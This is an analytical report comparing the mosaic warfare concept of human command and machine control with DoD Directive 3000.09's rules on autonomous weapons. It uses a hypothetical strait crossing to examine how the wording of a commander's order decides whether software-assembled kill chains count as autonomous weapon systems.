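# Mosaic Warfare's Human Command and Machine Control under DoD Directive 3000.09

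## What are mosaic warfare and Directive 3000.09?

Mosaic warfare is a concept for fighting with many small, specialized military units that can quickly combine and recombine as the situation changes. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began promoting it in 2017. In its best-known version, people decide what a force should do and software works out which units will do it. DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the US Department of Defense's policy on weapons that carry out some or all of an attack without a person's involvement. The department first issued it in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. Its central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons.

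Mosaic warfare is a proposal about how a whole force might fight, and no one in the US military has to follow it. Directive 3000.09 binds the entire department, but its rules apply to weapon systems rather than to how a whole force fights.

### From a kill chain to a mosaic force

A kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it and checking the result. US forces usually count six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose an enemy has hidden a truck-mounted missile launcher near a coast road. A surveillance drone spots a vehicle that might be the launcher (find). Analysts identify the vehicle and its exact location (fix), and the drone keeps it in view when it moves (track). An officer decides that it is a lawful target worth attacking and chooses a weapon (target). An aircraft drops a bomb (engage), and the drone checks whether the launcher still works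 (assess).

The simplest arrangement puts every step on one platform. A fighter pilot can detect an enemy aircraft on the fighter's own radar, track it, fire one of the fighter's missiles and watch the result. This self-contained kill chain is quick and needs no radio link to anyone else, but it is limited to the range of one aircraft's sensors and weapons, and losing the aircraft means losing the whole chain.

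A fixed network spreads the steps over several platforms. In the US Navy's Naval Integrated Fire Control-Counter Air system, a radar plane can detect a low-flying missile that is still below a warship's horizon and send the track to the ship, which can then fire before its own radar detects the missile. This greatly extends the chain's reach, but engineers had to connect those particular systems in advance, which took years. If the radar plane is lost, another sensor can replace it only if engineers have already connected that sensor to the network.

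With enough of these connections, the network becomes a kill web, in which many different sensors, decision points and weapons can form a kill chain. A satellite might find the launcher on the coast road and an army rocket battery might hit it, or a submarine might fire instead if the battery is busy. In the early designs, planners still worked out the possible combinations before the mission, so the force had more options but could not easily create new ones.

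A mosaic force is meant to create new kill chains during a mission. Its units are smaller and do less individually: one drone carries a camera, another a jammer, a third only a radio relay. A commander might order that no launcher on the coast road be able to fire for the next six hours. Software called the control system then identifies nearby units that can help and proposes a course of action, a plan that includes which units do what. The result is a machine-assembled kill chain, in which software has chosen and linked the sensors, relays and weapons for that task. If the enemy shoots down the jammer an hour later, the control system can propose a replacement, perhaps a decoy launched from a ship. Changing the chain's members or their jobs is called recomposition.

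### Where the concept came from

DARPA's Strategic Technology Office presented mosaic warfare publicly in August 2017. The name comes from a comparison with jigsaw puzzles, whose pieces each fit in only one place. Mosaic tiles can go almost anywhere, and the picture survives the loss of a few. The United States relied on small numbers of expensive, highly capable aircraft and ships, which took decades to replace and which China and Russia had learned to find and attack. To address this, DARPA proposed spreading the same functions over many cheaper units, in combinations that an opponent could not easily predict or disable.

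Two think-tank studies then described this future force more fully. The Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies' *Restoring America's Military Competitiveness* (2019) treated mosaic warfare mainly as a question of force design, meaning what to buy and how far to break up today's multipurpose platforms. In February 2020, Bryan Clark, Dan Patt and Harrison Schramm of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA) published *Mosaic Warfare*, which paid much more attention to decisions. They argued that a force with so many possible combinations would overwhelm a human staff. They proposed human command and machine control, in which people set the plan and the tasks while software proposes and coordinates the forces that carry them out.

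The CSBA report is the natural one to compare with the directive because it is the one that sets out which jobs people and machines would do. DARPA sponsored it, and Patt had helped lead the DARPA office where the concept began, so it is best read as a detailed account of the idea by people who favored it.

### What a DoD directive is

A DoD directive is an order from the department's leaders to the department itself. Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, approved the current version of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It binds the military services, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands that run operations and every other part of the department. It covers both lethal and non-lethal force, and applies throughout a weapon's life, from design and purchase through testing to use in combat.

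Congress did not enact Directive 3000.09, but the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defense policy bill for fiscal year 2027 would write the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Until such a provision passes, the executive branch can rewrite the policy without a vote in Congress. It cannot rewrite the law of war in the same way, and the duty to obey that law, which the directive repeats, would remain even if the directive were canceled.

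The department can also waive part of the policy, the senior review that certain autonomous weapon systems must pass before formal development and again before fielding. Under paragraph 4.2, any of four senior officials may ask the Deputy Secretary for this waiver "in cases of urgent military need". The clause does not mention the requirement to design weapons for appropriate human judgment, which is in a different paragraph. Section 1061 of the defense policy act for fiscal year 2026, as AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* summarizes it, requires the Pentagon to give the defense committees a description of each weapon that receives a waiver, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration.

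Outsiders have a harder time seeing how closely the department follows its own rules. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* describes the Pentagon as largely unforthcoming about which weapons have gone through the directive's review. In October 2026, a congressional watchdog reported that Pentagon projects with AI capabilities do not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Those guidelines overlap with the directive, which requires weapons that use AI to conform to the department's responsible AI strategy. The finding therefore gives some reason for caution, though it is not evidence that the department has failed to follow the directive.

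### Its purpose and its three categories of weapon

The directive has three stated purposes: to set policy and assign responsibilities for autonomy in weapons, to create a working group to support the senior reviewers, and to set guidelines to reduce the chance and consequences of failures that lead to "unintended engagements". An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, including unacceptable collateral damage. The aim is to reduce that risk to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job. The Department of Defense adds in its glossary that this does not mean minimizing risk by never firing.

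How the directive classifies a weapon system depends on whether an operator or the system selects the target. The directive defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. One example is the AMRAAM air-to-air missile. The pilot selects an enemy aircraft and fires, and the missile uses its own radar to home in during the last part of its flight. Software in a semi-autonomous system may find and track possible targets, alert the operator to them, rank the ones already selected, determine when to fire and guide the weapon to its target, as long as the operator keeps control over which targets are selected.

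Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to detect and attack enemy radar transmitters since the early 1990s, and it arguably meets the Pentagon's definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). The person who launches a Harpy decides to attack radars in an area, and the drone finds the particular radar.

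An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system also selects and engages targets by itself, but its operator can stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. The Patriot air defense system works this way in its automatic mode, in which it fires at incoming missiles unless a crew member prevents it. Supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons, not semi-autonomous ones, because the operator can stop an engagement but does not select the target.

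The directive bans none of these. An autonomous weapon may need senior approval, though some defensive uses are exempt. The policy's exclusions include cyberspace capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems. A mosaic force would contain many unarmed drones and a lot of software, so these exclusions matter more to it than they did to the weapons of 2012.

The boundary between the glossary's categories is less clear in practice, partly because of the word "intended". Just Security cites the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", meaning that the operator supervises, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on whether to attack. If so, a weapon capable of autonomous operation is in service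 as a semi-autonomous one because of how people have chosen to run it.

The other reason is the phrase "specific target group", which means a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and not a type of target, such as every tank of a certain model. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The operator did select that formation, but it is uncertain whether the swarm may now hunt for single tanks thought to have belonged to it. The delay between selection and attack makes the definition hard to apply here, even without a mosaic force.

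### The versions, from 2012 to 2023

Ash Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued the first version of the directive on November 21, 2012. It defined an autonomous weapon system as one that could select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator". A minor revision in May 2017 left the policy essentially unchanged.

The full revision took effect on January 25, 2023. According to Breaking Defense, the text grew from 15 pages to 24, adding paragraphs on ethical principles for AI and a full-page flowchart to help officials decide whether a weapon needs senior review. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) also highlighted the new working group. The revision also adjusted the exemptions from review. In the definition of an autonomous weapon system, "human operator" became "operator".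 This change is smaller than it looks because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. Software that directs a weapon is therefore not an operator under the directive, even if it does much of the work an operator used to do.

### The 2026 order for an update

On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security. It gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense, 90 days to issue an update to Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The stated aims were to account for rapidly changing AI capabilities and to ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command.

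The memorandum specifies no changes to the directive, but it requires the new version to be consistent with the administration's general policy on military AI. That policy calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also calls for reliable and controllable AI, rigorous testing, and for commanders to remain accountable. A drafter could cite it to support a shorter review process or stricter testing.

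Members of Congress reacted mostly to the first possibility. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on June 12. According to his office's summary of the letter, he warned that a revision that shortened testing, cut safeguards or limited human judgment could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that the United States could lose access to bases and airspace in allied countries as a result. He asked whether the department had studied the danger that an adversary might deliberately provoke an incident. DefenseScoop reported that he also asked how the new version would guard against the risks of relying on targeting recommendations from AI decision-support systems, which advise people but do not apply force themselves. That question is the most relevant to mosaic warfare, where the control system mainly produces recommendations.

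Gallego had received no reply about a week later, when he spoke to the news site NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, was more concerned with pace and expected any policy on the subject to be out of date within about six months. He also wanted the discussion to include what adversaries were building. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who had worked on the 2023 revision, was not especially worried about an update, because he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. But he thought Congress could usefully write the human role in decisions about force into law.

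The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, and it sets out an approval procedure for weapons that select and engage targets with no further human intervention. Yet a Defense Department official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may describe how the department operates today, but it is wrong as an account of the written policy. Anyone who relied on it would misjudge how much an update could change in practice without changing the directive's wording on human control.

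The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft defense bill on June 10. Much of the language on autonomy came from a bill that Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons had introduced two days earlier, so it was probably in preparation before the president's order. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds requirements that weapons let people supervise them and intervene or stop them, and that they record the data and logic behind target selection. The Arms Control Association noted that the draft also largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona added a provision intended to keep authority over lethal force in human hands (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). NOTUS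 judged that the bill still did not spell out what human judgment would look like.

The 90 days ended on September 3, 2026. No updated directive had appeared in public by early December, so the 2023 version remains the latest published text. Readers can check for the current directive on the department's public issuances website. Some of the new guidance may never be public, since the White House also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum on the same 90-day schedule.

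### Two ways of dividing the work

While the update was pending, Just Security suggested that autonomy might in future lie less in individual weapons than in "a larger mesh of intelligent, interconnected platforms", which would strain policies written around the weapon system. Mosaic warfare is a plan for building such a mesh. In it, a commander sets the task and software proposes the forces to carry it out, whereas the directive describes an operator who selects the targets and a weapon that engages them. These roles do not correspond exactly. The commander who approves a course of action may not have selected any target in it, and the software that paired a sensor with a missile is not obviously part of either. Little published work compares the two schemes. Together they raise the questions of whether a person who commands a mosaic force is doing what the directive expects of a person,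 and when a kill chain assembled by software becomes an autonomous weapon system that needs senior review.

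## Which decisions does mosaic warfare give to commanders and which to machines?

Under human command and machine control, a commander writes the tasks and later approves a plan for carrying them out. Software does most of the work in between. After the approval, it is often unclear who decides what. *Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020) describes the early steps in some detail but gives very little on the attack itself.

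In a hypothetical case, an enemy has loaded troops onto landing ships in a harbor across a strait, and a US Marine major must keep them from coming ashore before dawn. The major has twelve drones, eight with cameras and four with small warheads and software that can recognize ships. The major also has four uncrewed boats with radars, jammers and radio relays, and three truck-mounted missile launchers, each with a crew of Marines. Ferries and cargo ships use the same water.

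### From task to plan

The major first forms an overall approach, which has to follow the intent of more senior commanders. The major chooses to attack in mid-strait rather than wait until the ships slow down near the beach. Through a computer interface, the major then tasks the control system with finding and tracking the landing ships, jamming their escorts' radars, and stopping the landing ships before 4 a.m. The system also requires an estimate of the enemy force's size and effectiveness, and the major enters eight landing ships and three escorts. A person makes all of these decisions. The software sizes its plans to the estimate, so if fourteen landing ships sail, the plan may be too small.

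The control system next works out which units the major can reach. It leaves out one launcher and two camera drones at the northern end of the strait because enemy jamming has cut them off. It may also leave out units that the tasks do not need, to keep the force small enough for one person to manage. The system therefore decides which units the major gets to consider. From these, the major chooses which to make available and holds back one boat to watch the harbor, leaving ten drones, three boats and two launchers.

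The software then queries each of these units about how well it could support the tasks. Clark and colleagues call the answers bids and compare the process to a ride-sharing app, which looks for a suitable car near the passenger. Each bid contains data such as the unit's distance, speed, mechanical condition and likelihood of success. A camera drone close to the ships' route makes a strong bid to track them, but a faulty camera would weaken the bid. No one in the major's command post compares the bids. Engineers would presumably have decided long before how much weight to give distance relative to, say, mechanical condition.

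The control system builds kill chains from the bids and tests them with modeling and simulation. It then proposes one or more courses of action, which give the units, tactics and movements for each task. In the first plan for the strait, six camera drones follow the ships, two boats jam the escorts, the third boat relays the ships' positions to shore, and both launchers fire. The second plan adds the four armed drones, which attack from the far side. The software may propose some plans that a human staff would not normally consider. Clark and colleagues count such plans as an advantage even when they look less likely to succeed, because the enemy would not expect them either.

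The quality of the plans depends on how well the software predicts their results. A detailed simulation that takes minutes to run can't inform a decision due in seconds, so the authors suggest adding machine learning models that compare a plan with past actions by similar forces. They acknowledge that training data would be scarce for some jobs. The examples for jamming air defense radars, which is close to what the major's boats have to do, might come from simulated radars.

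In *DoD's JADC2 Strategy Should Empower Mission Command*, a later commentary on the Pentagon's plans for connecting its forces, Clark and Patt doubted that software could build each plan from scratch in the time available. They proposed that the software instead adapt "playbooks" of earlier operations, real or simulated. This should be faster, but the resulting plans may surprise the enemy less.

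### How closely the commander checks the plan

The major and any staff check the plans against the strategy and the orders from above. The major picks the first plan because, with ferries nearby, a Marine at the launcher seems safer than an armed drone. If neither plan had been acceptable, the major could have changed the tasks and run the software again. In the wargames, commanders who rejected every option had to do this because they could not write a plan by hand, a rule that helped keep players from returning to predictable habits. Under the same rule, the major could veto any plan but could shape its details only by rewording the tasks.

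Review takes time, during which units may move out of position, lose contact or come under attack. Clark and colleagues accept this delay, which they expect to be much shorter than in ordinary staff planning. Review also limits how many tasks one commander can take on.

They expect commanders to scrutinize the software's recommendations at first and revise plans before issuing orders. As the software improved and built up a record of good results, commanders might accept its proposals more readily. Its role could also expand from advising to managing the execution of tasks, including sending the orders that human staffs had sent at first. To trust the software, commanders would need explanations of its proposals, such as a diagram of the planned movements, the parts of each kill chain and the communications they need. Such explanations are harder to produce with machine learning, because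 its predictions are difficult to trace back to the data.

This is a forecast, although players in the wargames accepted most of the proposals quickly. If it is right, the approval step could stay in the process for years while commanders put less and less thought into it. A successor who has seen a hundred good recommendations might spend twenty seconds on the two plans that the major might have studied for twenty minutes.

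Clark and colleagues propose limiting machines to narrow AI, which does particular jobs such as predicting how a plan will turn out. They contrast this with what they call general AI, such as a control system that decides what tasks to do, writes its own task orders and approves its own plan. In their scheme, then, a person still chooses the tasks and approves the plan, however brief that approval becomes.

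### Why command follows communications

Clark and colleagues propose that commanders control the forces they can reach, with command relationships changing as communications links do. They call this Context-Centric C3 (command, control and communications). Armed forces usually decide who commands whom first and then try to build communications to match. Clark and colleagues think the Pentagon's network projects have failed partly because this approach required a network that would reach everywhere and survive attack, which may be impossible or unaffordable. An enemy that can jam long-distance links could cut a distant headquarters off from the strait just as the landing ships sail.

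When one commander cannot reliably reach a whole force, the control system would split the force into cells, each with its own commander and links good enough to keep its units in contact. Closely related tasks would stay under one commander, because two commanders who could not talk to each other might set conflicting priorities. Inside a cell, a unit would need to reach only one other unit, which would pass its messages on.

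Suppose the launcher and the two drones in the north cannot reach the major but can reach a captain farther up the coast. The control system could put them in a cell under the captain. Clark and Patt also describe networks that organize themselves around the commanders who can connect with the most units needed for the mission. A program therefore helps decide which person commands a weapon.

The captain probably has no planning staff. US forces already expect junior leaders to act on their own initiative when they lose touch with headquarters, a practice known as mission command. Clark and Patt want to make this the normal way of operating, since a commander near the fighting has fresher information and can better choose exactly when to attack. But Clark warned in *The Emergence of Decision-Centric Warfare* (2021) that junior commanders without staffs may fall back on tactics the enemy can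 predict. Software would offer them less obvious plans, but they would have no one to check those plans with, so a captain who is cut off might depend on the software more than a general with a full staff does.

### What units do once they have orders

Clark and colleagues write that units in a mosaic force would "operate autonomously once tasked". They define autonomy as the delegation of a defined portion of decision-making to a person, a machine or a combination of the two, and their units include crewed ships and infantry squads. Operating autonomously therefore does not necessarily mean that a weapon picks its own target. The term applies to a launcher crew that carries out the major's order without further instructions as well as to an armed drone that hunts for a ship by itself.

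During an outage, each unit would use its own sensors and a model that predicts where the other units are and what they are doing. This is meant to keep units out of each other's way and coordinate their actions. Clark and colleagues cite ride-sharing as a precedent, along with a patent for a self-driving car that adjusts to the predicted behavior of other vehicles.

At 2:10 a.m. the relay boat's radio fails for ten minutes, and two camera drones lose contact with each other. From the plan and the second drone's last known course, the first drone predicts that the second is still following the rear half of the convoy, so it stays with the front half. If the second drone has crashed, no one is watching four of the landing ships. Similarly, if one launcher wrongly predicts which ship the other has attacked, the two could waste missiles on one ship and let another through.

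How much an uncrewed unit can do alone depends on how complicated the job is and how long it lasts. Clark (2023) told a House subcommittee that calling such systems "autonomous" overstates their independence, since they rely on other units for support such as navigation and logistics. He suggested that the Air Force use its planned combat drones for jamming rather than expect them to evade threats and deliver weapons in heavily contested areas. The major's first plan similarly uses uncrewed boats to jam the escorts and crewed launchers to fire.

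### Who chooses the ships and who decides to fire

The major's order to stop the landing ships did not identify eight specific vessels. If a drone had photographed them leaving the harbor, the major could have attached the pictures and ordered an attack on those ships alone. A broader order might cover any landing ship between two headlands, and the software would have to work out which vessels were landing ships. An order to prevent a landing would leave even more undecided, including whether to sink the escorts.

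All of these orders would fit the CSBA process. In the wargames, a task order gave the nature, context, priority, timing, risk tolerance and location of a task. A commander could list targets under one of those headings but did not have to. The proposed plan does not have to list them either, so the major could approve it before any drone had found a landing ship. Clark and colleagues also see a benefit in commanders spending less time devising tactics against specific targets, which suggests that they had the broader kind of order in mind, though they do not say so. The wording of the order would matter under the directive because its categories depend on whether an operator selected the targets.

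In his 2021 paper, Clark adds that commanders set constraints as well as tasks and priorities. For example, the major could forbid an attack on any ship until two drones had identified it. Clark does not say which constraints a commander would have to set or how exact they would have to be.

At 2:30 a.m. a camera drone's software identifies a landing ship, and the relay boat sends its position to a launcher. The major might have to approve the shot. The launcher crew might decide for themselves, perhaps after seeing the drone's picture and perhaps with only a dot on a map. Or the launcher might fire automatically, based on the plan the major approved an hour earlier. Clark and colleagues do not choose among these arrangements. They want the process to work where "supervision and consultation may not be possible", so it could not depend on reaching the major before every shot. They do not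 rule out requiring the major's approval while the link is working.

Units would also report back when they encountered conditions the commander had listed in advance, such as an unexpected enemy force. The major could add a ferry near the target to that list, but a unit that reported a ferry would not necessarily hold its fire until the major replied.

Clark, Patt and Schramm come close to this question in other writings but do not answer it. Their April 2019 article suggested building the control function into individual units, much as programmers build target search and engagement tactics into today's autonomous weapons. The comparison concerns where the software would run, and they did not propose that it decide when to fire. In his 2023 testimony, Clark said that more operator involvement would probably reduce performance in most missions. He was discussing people who act as go-betweens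 for machines, not people who approve attacks, but the remark does show his general preference.

Some writers doubt that approving each strike would keep people in control. According to an opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026), a request to approve or veto one strike comes far too late in the exchange between people and AI. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, an essay from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war center at West Point, argues that approval of each attack cannot be the main safeguard because modern electronic warfare destroys the conditions it needs. The exceptions include drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, which an enemy cannot jam. The essay also argues that an operator who approves machine-generated targets in seconds is not exercising judgment.

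The jamming objection is strong against a rule that the major must approve every shot, but weaker against letting the launcher crew decide, because they sit beside the missile and can stop it without a radio link. However, the crew may have no independent way to tell whether the dot on their map is a landing ship or a ferry.

### When the force changes in mid-mission

By 2:45 a.m. the enemy has destroyed one launcher and the other has run out of missiles. Three landing ships are still afloat, and the control system finds that two of the armed drones are close enough to attack them. Using the drones in place of the launchers would not change the task. But the launchers had crews and the drones do not, so the switch would remove the last person from the kill chain unless someone had to approve it. It would also bring back the weapon that the major had decided against.

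Clark and colleagues clearly want this flexibility. They describe recomposition both before and during an operation, and suggest that commanders may approve plans faster because they can modify them later. They do not say who approves the modifications. The control system could send a new plan to the major, as it did the first time. If it had already taken over managing tasks, it might change the plan itself and report the change afterward. In an outage, the units' own software might have to change the plan.

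They also don't separate minor changes from serious ones. If one boat takes over as a radio relay from another, the major may not need to know until later. Replacing a crewed launcher with an armed drone is a much larger change, yet both count as recomposition. The clearest safeguard in their process comes near the beginning, when the commander chooses which units to make available. If the major had withheld the armed drones at that point, the control system could not have assigned them later, but the force available to stop the last three ships would have been smaller.

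Clark's 2021 paper does put people in charge of one kind of recomposition. A cell on the regional combatant commander's staff would keep assessing the available forces and order new combinations when the gain justified the extra transport, supplies and communications. The cell would decide which units from different services should work together in the region, but it would not help much at 2:45 a.m., with three ships still heading for the beach. In a study for the Hudson Institute, Clark, Patt and Timothy Walton wrote that commanders in the field will need to be able to identify and implement new combinations of forces. That would let the major or the captain make changes, but it does not require either to approve each one.

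The choice would be harder if the nearest replacement were an allied launcher, because its crew might have different rules of engagement, the orders that govern when troops may use force. Air University's *Autonomous Systems, National ROE, and Legal Frameworks in Coalition Mosaic Warfare* lists as an open research question how a force that rapidly reconfigures its sensors, decision-makers and weapons would account for such differences.

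## Does the line between command and control match the directive's line between operator and weapon?

The two lines do not match. Mosaic warfare divides work by level, with people setting the tasks and software coordinating the units, whereas the directive's categories depend on who selects the target. In a mosaic force, either a person or a machine could select it. If a major wrote every task and approved every plan but never identified a ship to attack, a drone that then found and sank one would be acting as an autonomous weapon. But software could do all the coordination that Clark and colleagues assign to it, down to choosing which missile to use, and the missile would still be a semi-autonomous weapon if a Marine had picked the ship.

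This is an inference from reading the two texts together. The table compares, function by function, Clark and colleagues' 2020 report on mosaic warfare with the Department of Defense's 2023 text of the directive.

| Function | Who does it in mosaic warfare | What the directive provides |
|---|---|---|
| Setting strategy | The commander, following the intent of superiors | No rule on who does it |
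| Writing the task | The commander, through a computer interface | No rule on tasks as such. A task selects a target only if it identifies an individual target or a specific target group |
| Choosing available units | Software lists the units in contact, and the commander chooses among them | No rule on who chooses, but combatant commanders must use each weapon in line with its approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous (2.12.a) |
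| Finding targets | Crewed and uncrewed units, some with recognition software | Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may acquire, track and identify potential targets |
| Selecting targets | Not settled. The commander may list targets in the task but does not have to | If an operator selects, the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the weapon can select by itself, it is autonomous |
| Pairing weapons with targets | The control system, using the units' bids | Not mentioned. It appears compatible with a semi-autonomous weapon if an operator has selected the target |
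| Timing the shot | Not settled. It could be the commander, a crew or the weapon | Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may time the shot at a selected target |
| Approving the plan | The commander and any staff | No rule on plans as such. Approval selects targets only if the plan identifies them |
| Replacing a lost unit | The control system can propose or make the change, but who approves it is not settled | No rule on who does it. The replacement may differ from the lost unit in who selects the target |
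| Terminal guidance | Not discussed, but presumably the missile or drone | Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may home in on selected targets |

Most rows show no conflict because the directive has no rule about who sets strategy, writes tasks or approves plans. A weapon's category depends on whether the operator or the weapon selects targets, and Clark and colleagues left that row open.

The directive classifies weapons rather than orders. Paragraph 2.12.a connects the two by requiring combatant commanders to use a weapon consistently with its approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous. If a task order lets the weapon select which ship to attack, the force needs a weapon approved to do that. Without one, a person must select the ship before the weapon attacks.

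### What a semi-autonomous weapon may do by itself

Suppose one of the major's armed drones flies over the strait as a semi-autonomous weapon. It is allowed to detect eleven vessels, track them and identify which are probably landing ships. It may also send pictures of those ships to an operator, which the glossary calls cuing. Once the operator has picked three, the drone may set the order of attack, time its dive and steer itself into the hull. The glossary's list of permitted functions is open-ended, so software may do other jobs too, as long as the operator still selects the targets.

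A semi-autonomous weapon can still do a great deal by itself. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, quadcopter drones attacked airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, people picked the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the radio link, identify and prioritize targets with computer vision, and detonate by themselves. Those drones would probably count as semi-autonomous under the American definition.

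The glossary refers to identifying targets in two senses. Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may identify "potential targets", but target selection is itself the "identification" of a target or a specific group of targets "for engagement". The difference is whether someone still has to decide on the attack. If a drone labels a vessel as a landing ship and an operator then decides whether to attack it, the drone has identified a potential target. If the drone has orders to attack every landing ship it finds, the same label triggers an attack, so the recognition software has in effect selected the target.

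In 2012 the Department of Defense defined target selection as the "determination" that a target is to be engaged, a word that described a decision more clearly than its replacement does. The new wording probably did not move the line between operator and weapon. Scharre (2023), who led the Pentagon working group that drafted the original directive, annotated the new text in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* and found that the semi-autonomous definition had not changed in substance.

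The semi-autonomous category also includes "fire and forget" missiles and missiles that lock on to a target only after launch. No one can steer such a missile away once its seeker has found the wrong ship, so its users rely on tactics, such as where and when they fire, to maximize the chance that the seeker will find only targets an operator has selected. The missile may do the last part of the search alone, but the operator has to choose the target before that search begins.

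Jamming makes the condition harder to meet. The 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if they lost their radio link, they would not select and engage targets that an authorized operator had not already selected. The 2023 text has no such clause, although Clark and colleagues expect lost links in a major war. The definition still leads to much the same result, because a drone that lost contact and moved on to a ship no operator had selected would no longer be working as a semi-autonomous weapon.

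The major also may not count as an operator. The directive repeatedly refers to "commanders and operators" as if they were different people, and paragraph 1.2.b distinguishes those who authorize or direct the use of a weapon from those who operate it. This hardly matters for a truck-mounted launcher, because the crew are plainly operators. But an armed drone has no crew, and the major may be the only person who has made any choice.

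Nothing in the glossary prevents one person from being both commander and operator. If the major could not be an operator, a drone sent to sink one ship that the major had named would not fit the semi-autonomous definition, which would be odd. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), former Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one for which "the human" chooses the target or specific target group and then activates the weapon. His wording avoids the question of whether that human is a commander or an operator. The examples below follow him and treat the major's choice as an operator's.

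### Four ways to word the order

In the narrowest order, the major would task the system with sinking one landing ship and attach its photograph and hull number. The major has then selected an individual target. The control system can still choose which armed drone to send, and the drone can search for the ship, recognize its hull number and time the dive. If the drone hits another vessel by mistake, the engagement is unintended, but the mistake does not make the drone an autonomous weapon, because the definition depends on what the weapon is intended to engage. If a missile sinks the ship first, the drone has nothing to attack until a person selects another target.

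The major might instead order an attack on the eight landing ships that a camera drone filmed leaving the harbor at midnight. This order closely fits the glossary, which gives "a particular flotilla of enemy vessels" as an example of a specific target group. The drones may choose which of the eight to attack. Work writes that once a human approves an attack on a specific group, a weapon can destroy any target in it autonomously and still count as semi-autonomous.

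Work's example of this kind of weapon is the CBU-105, which US forces used in Iraq in 2003. An aircraft drops a dispenser that guides itself over a group of vehicles and releases 40 small warheads, each of which can find and attack a vehicle by itself. Only seconds pass between release and attack. He points out that putting a person in control of each warhead would take 40 operators.

An order to attack a flotilla is harder to carry out if the ships scatter among the ferries. The same problem arises with the tank formation that Just Security describes, which broke up before the drone swarm arrived. If camera drones have kept each landing ship in view, an armed drone can still attack known members of the group. If they lost sight of the ships for forty minutes, the armed drone may be able to identify its target only as a landing ship in roughly the right place. It would then be attacking by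 type and location, although the major ordered an attack on one flotilla.

A broader order might give only a target type, a location and a deadline, such as "attack any tank landing ship between the two headlands before 4 a.m." This describes a type of target, not a specific target group. If an armed drone carries out the order alone, the drone selects the ship and is acting as an autonomous weapon. If the order goes to a launcher crew, who choose the ship from a camera drone's picture, an operator has selected the target and the missile is semi-autonomous.

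In both cases the major wrote the same words and may have approved the plan with the same care. The difference is which unit carries out the attack, and the control system proposed that unit. When the software replaces the launchers with armed drones at 2:45 a.m., the drones would therefore select the targets instead of the Marines if the order was to attack any tank landing ship. If the order was to attack the eight ships from the harbor, the major would still be the one who selected the targets, provided the drones could still tell which ships those were.

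Before 2023, the directive did not define "specific target group," so the major could have argued that the tank landing ships in the strait were one. Scharre writes that the term had caused considerable confusion. He calls the new definition the most significant clarification in the revised directive because it directly affects what counts as an autonomous weapon. In the strait, the definition distinguishes an order to attack one flotilla from an order to attack any ship of the same type.

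The broadest order, "stop the crossing", does not specify a type of target. Either a person or the software has to decide what to do about the escorts and about a ferry that seems to be carrying troops. Individual vessels then have to be chosen. The software might also propose a plan that relies mainly on jamming and sinks few vessels.

Under the CSBA process, however, the major sees a plan before the force carries it out. If the plan is to attack eight landing ships and includes pictures of them, the major selects a specific target group by approving it. Software suggested the targets, but that alone does not take the decision away from a person, because a semi-autonomous weapon may cue potential targets to an operator. If the plan is only for armed drones to attack landing ships and escorts as they find them, the major's approval selects no particular ship. A broad task can therefore end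 in a semi-autonomous attack, as long as a person identifies the targets before the weapon engages them.

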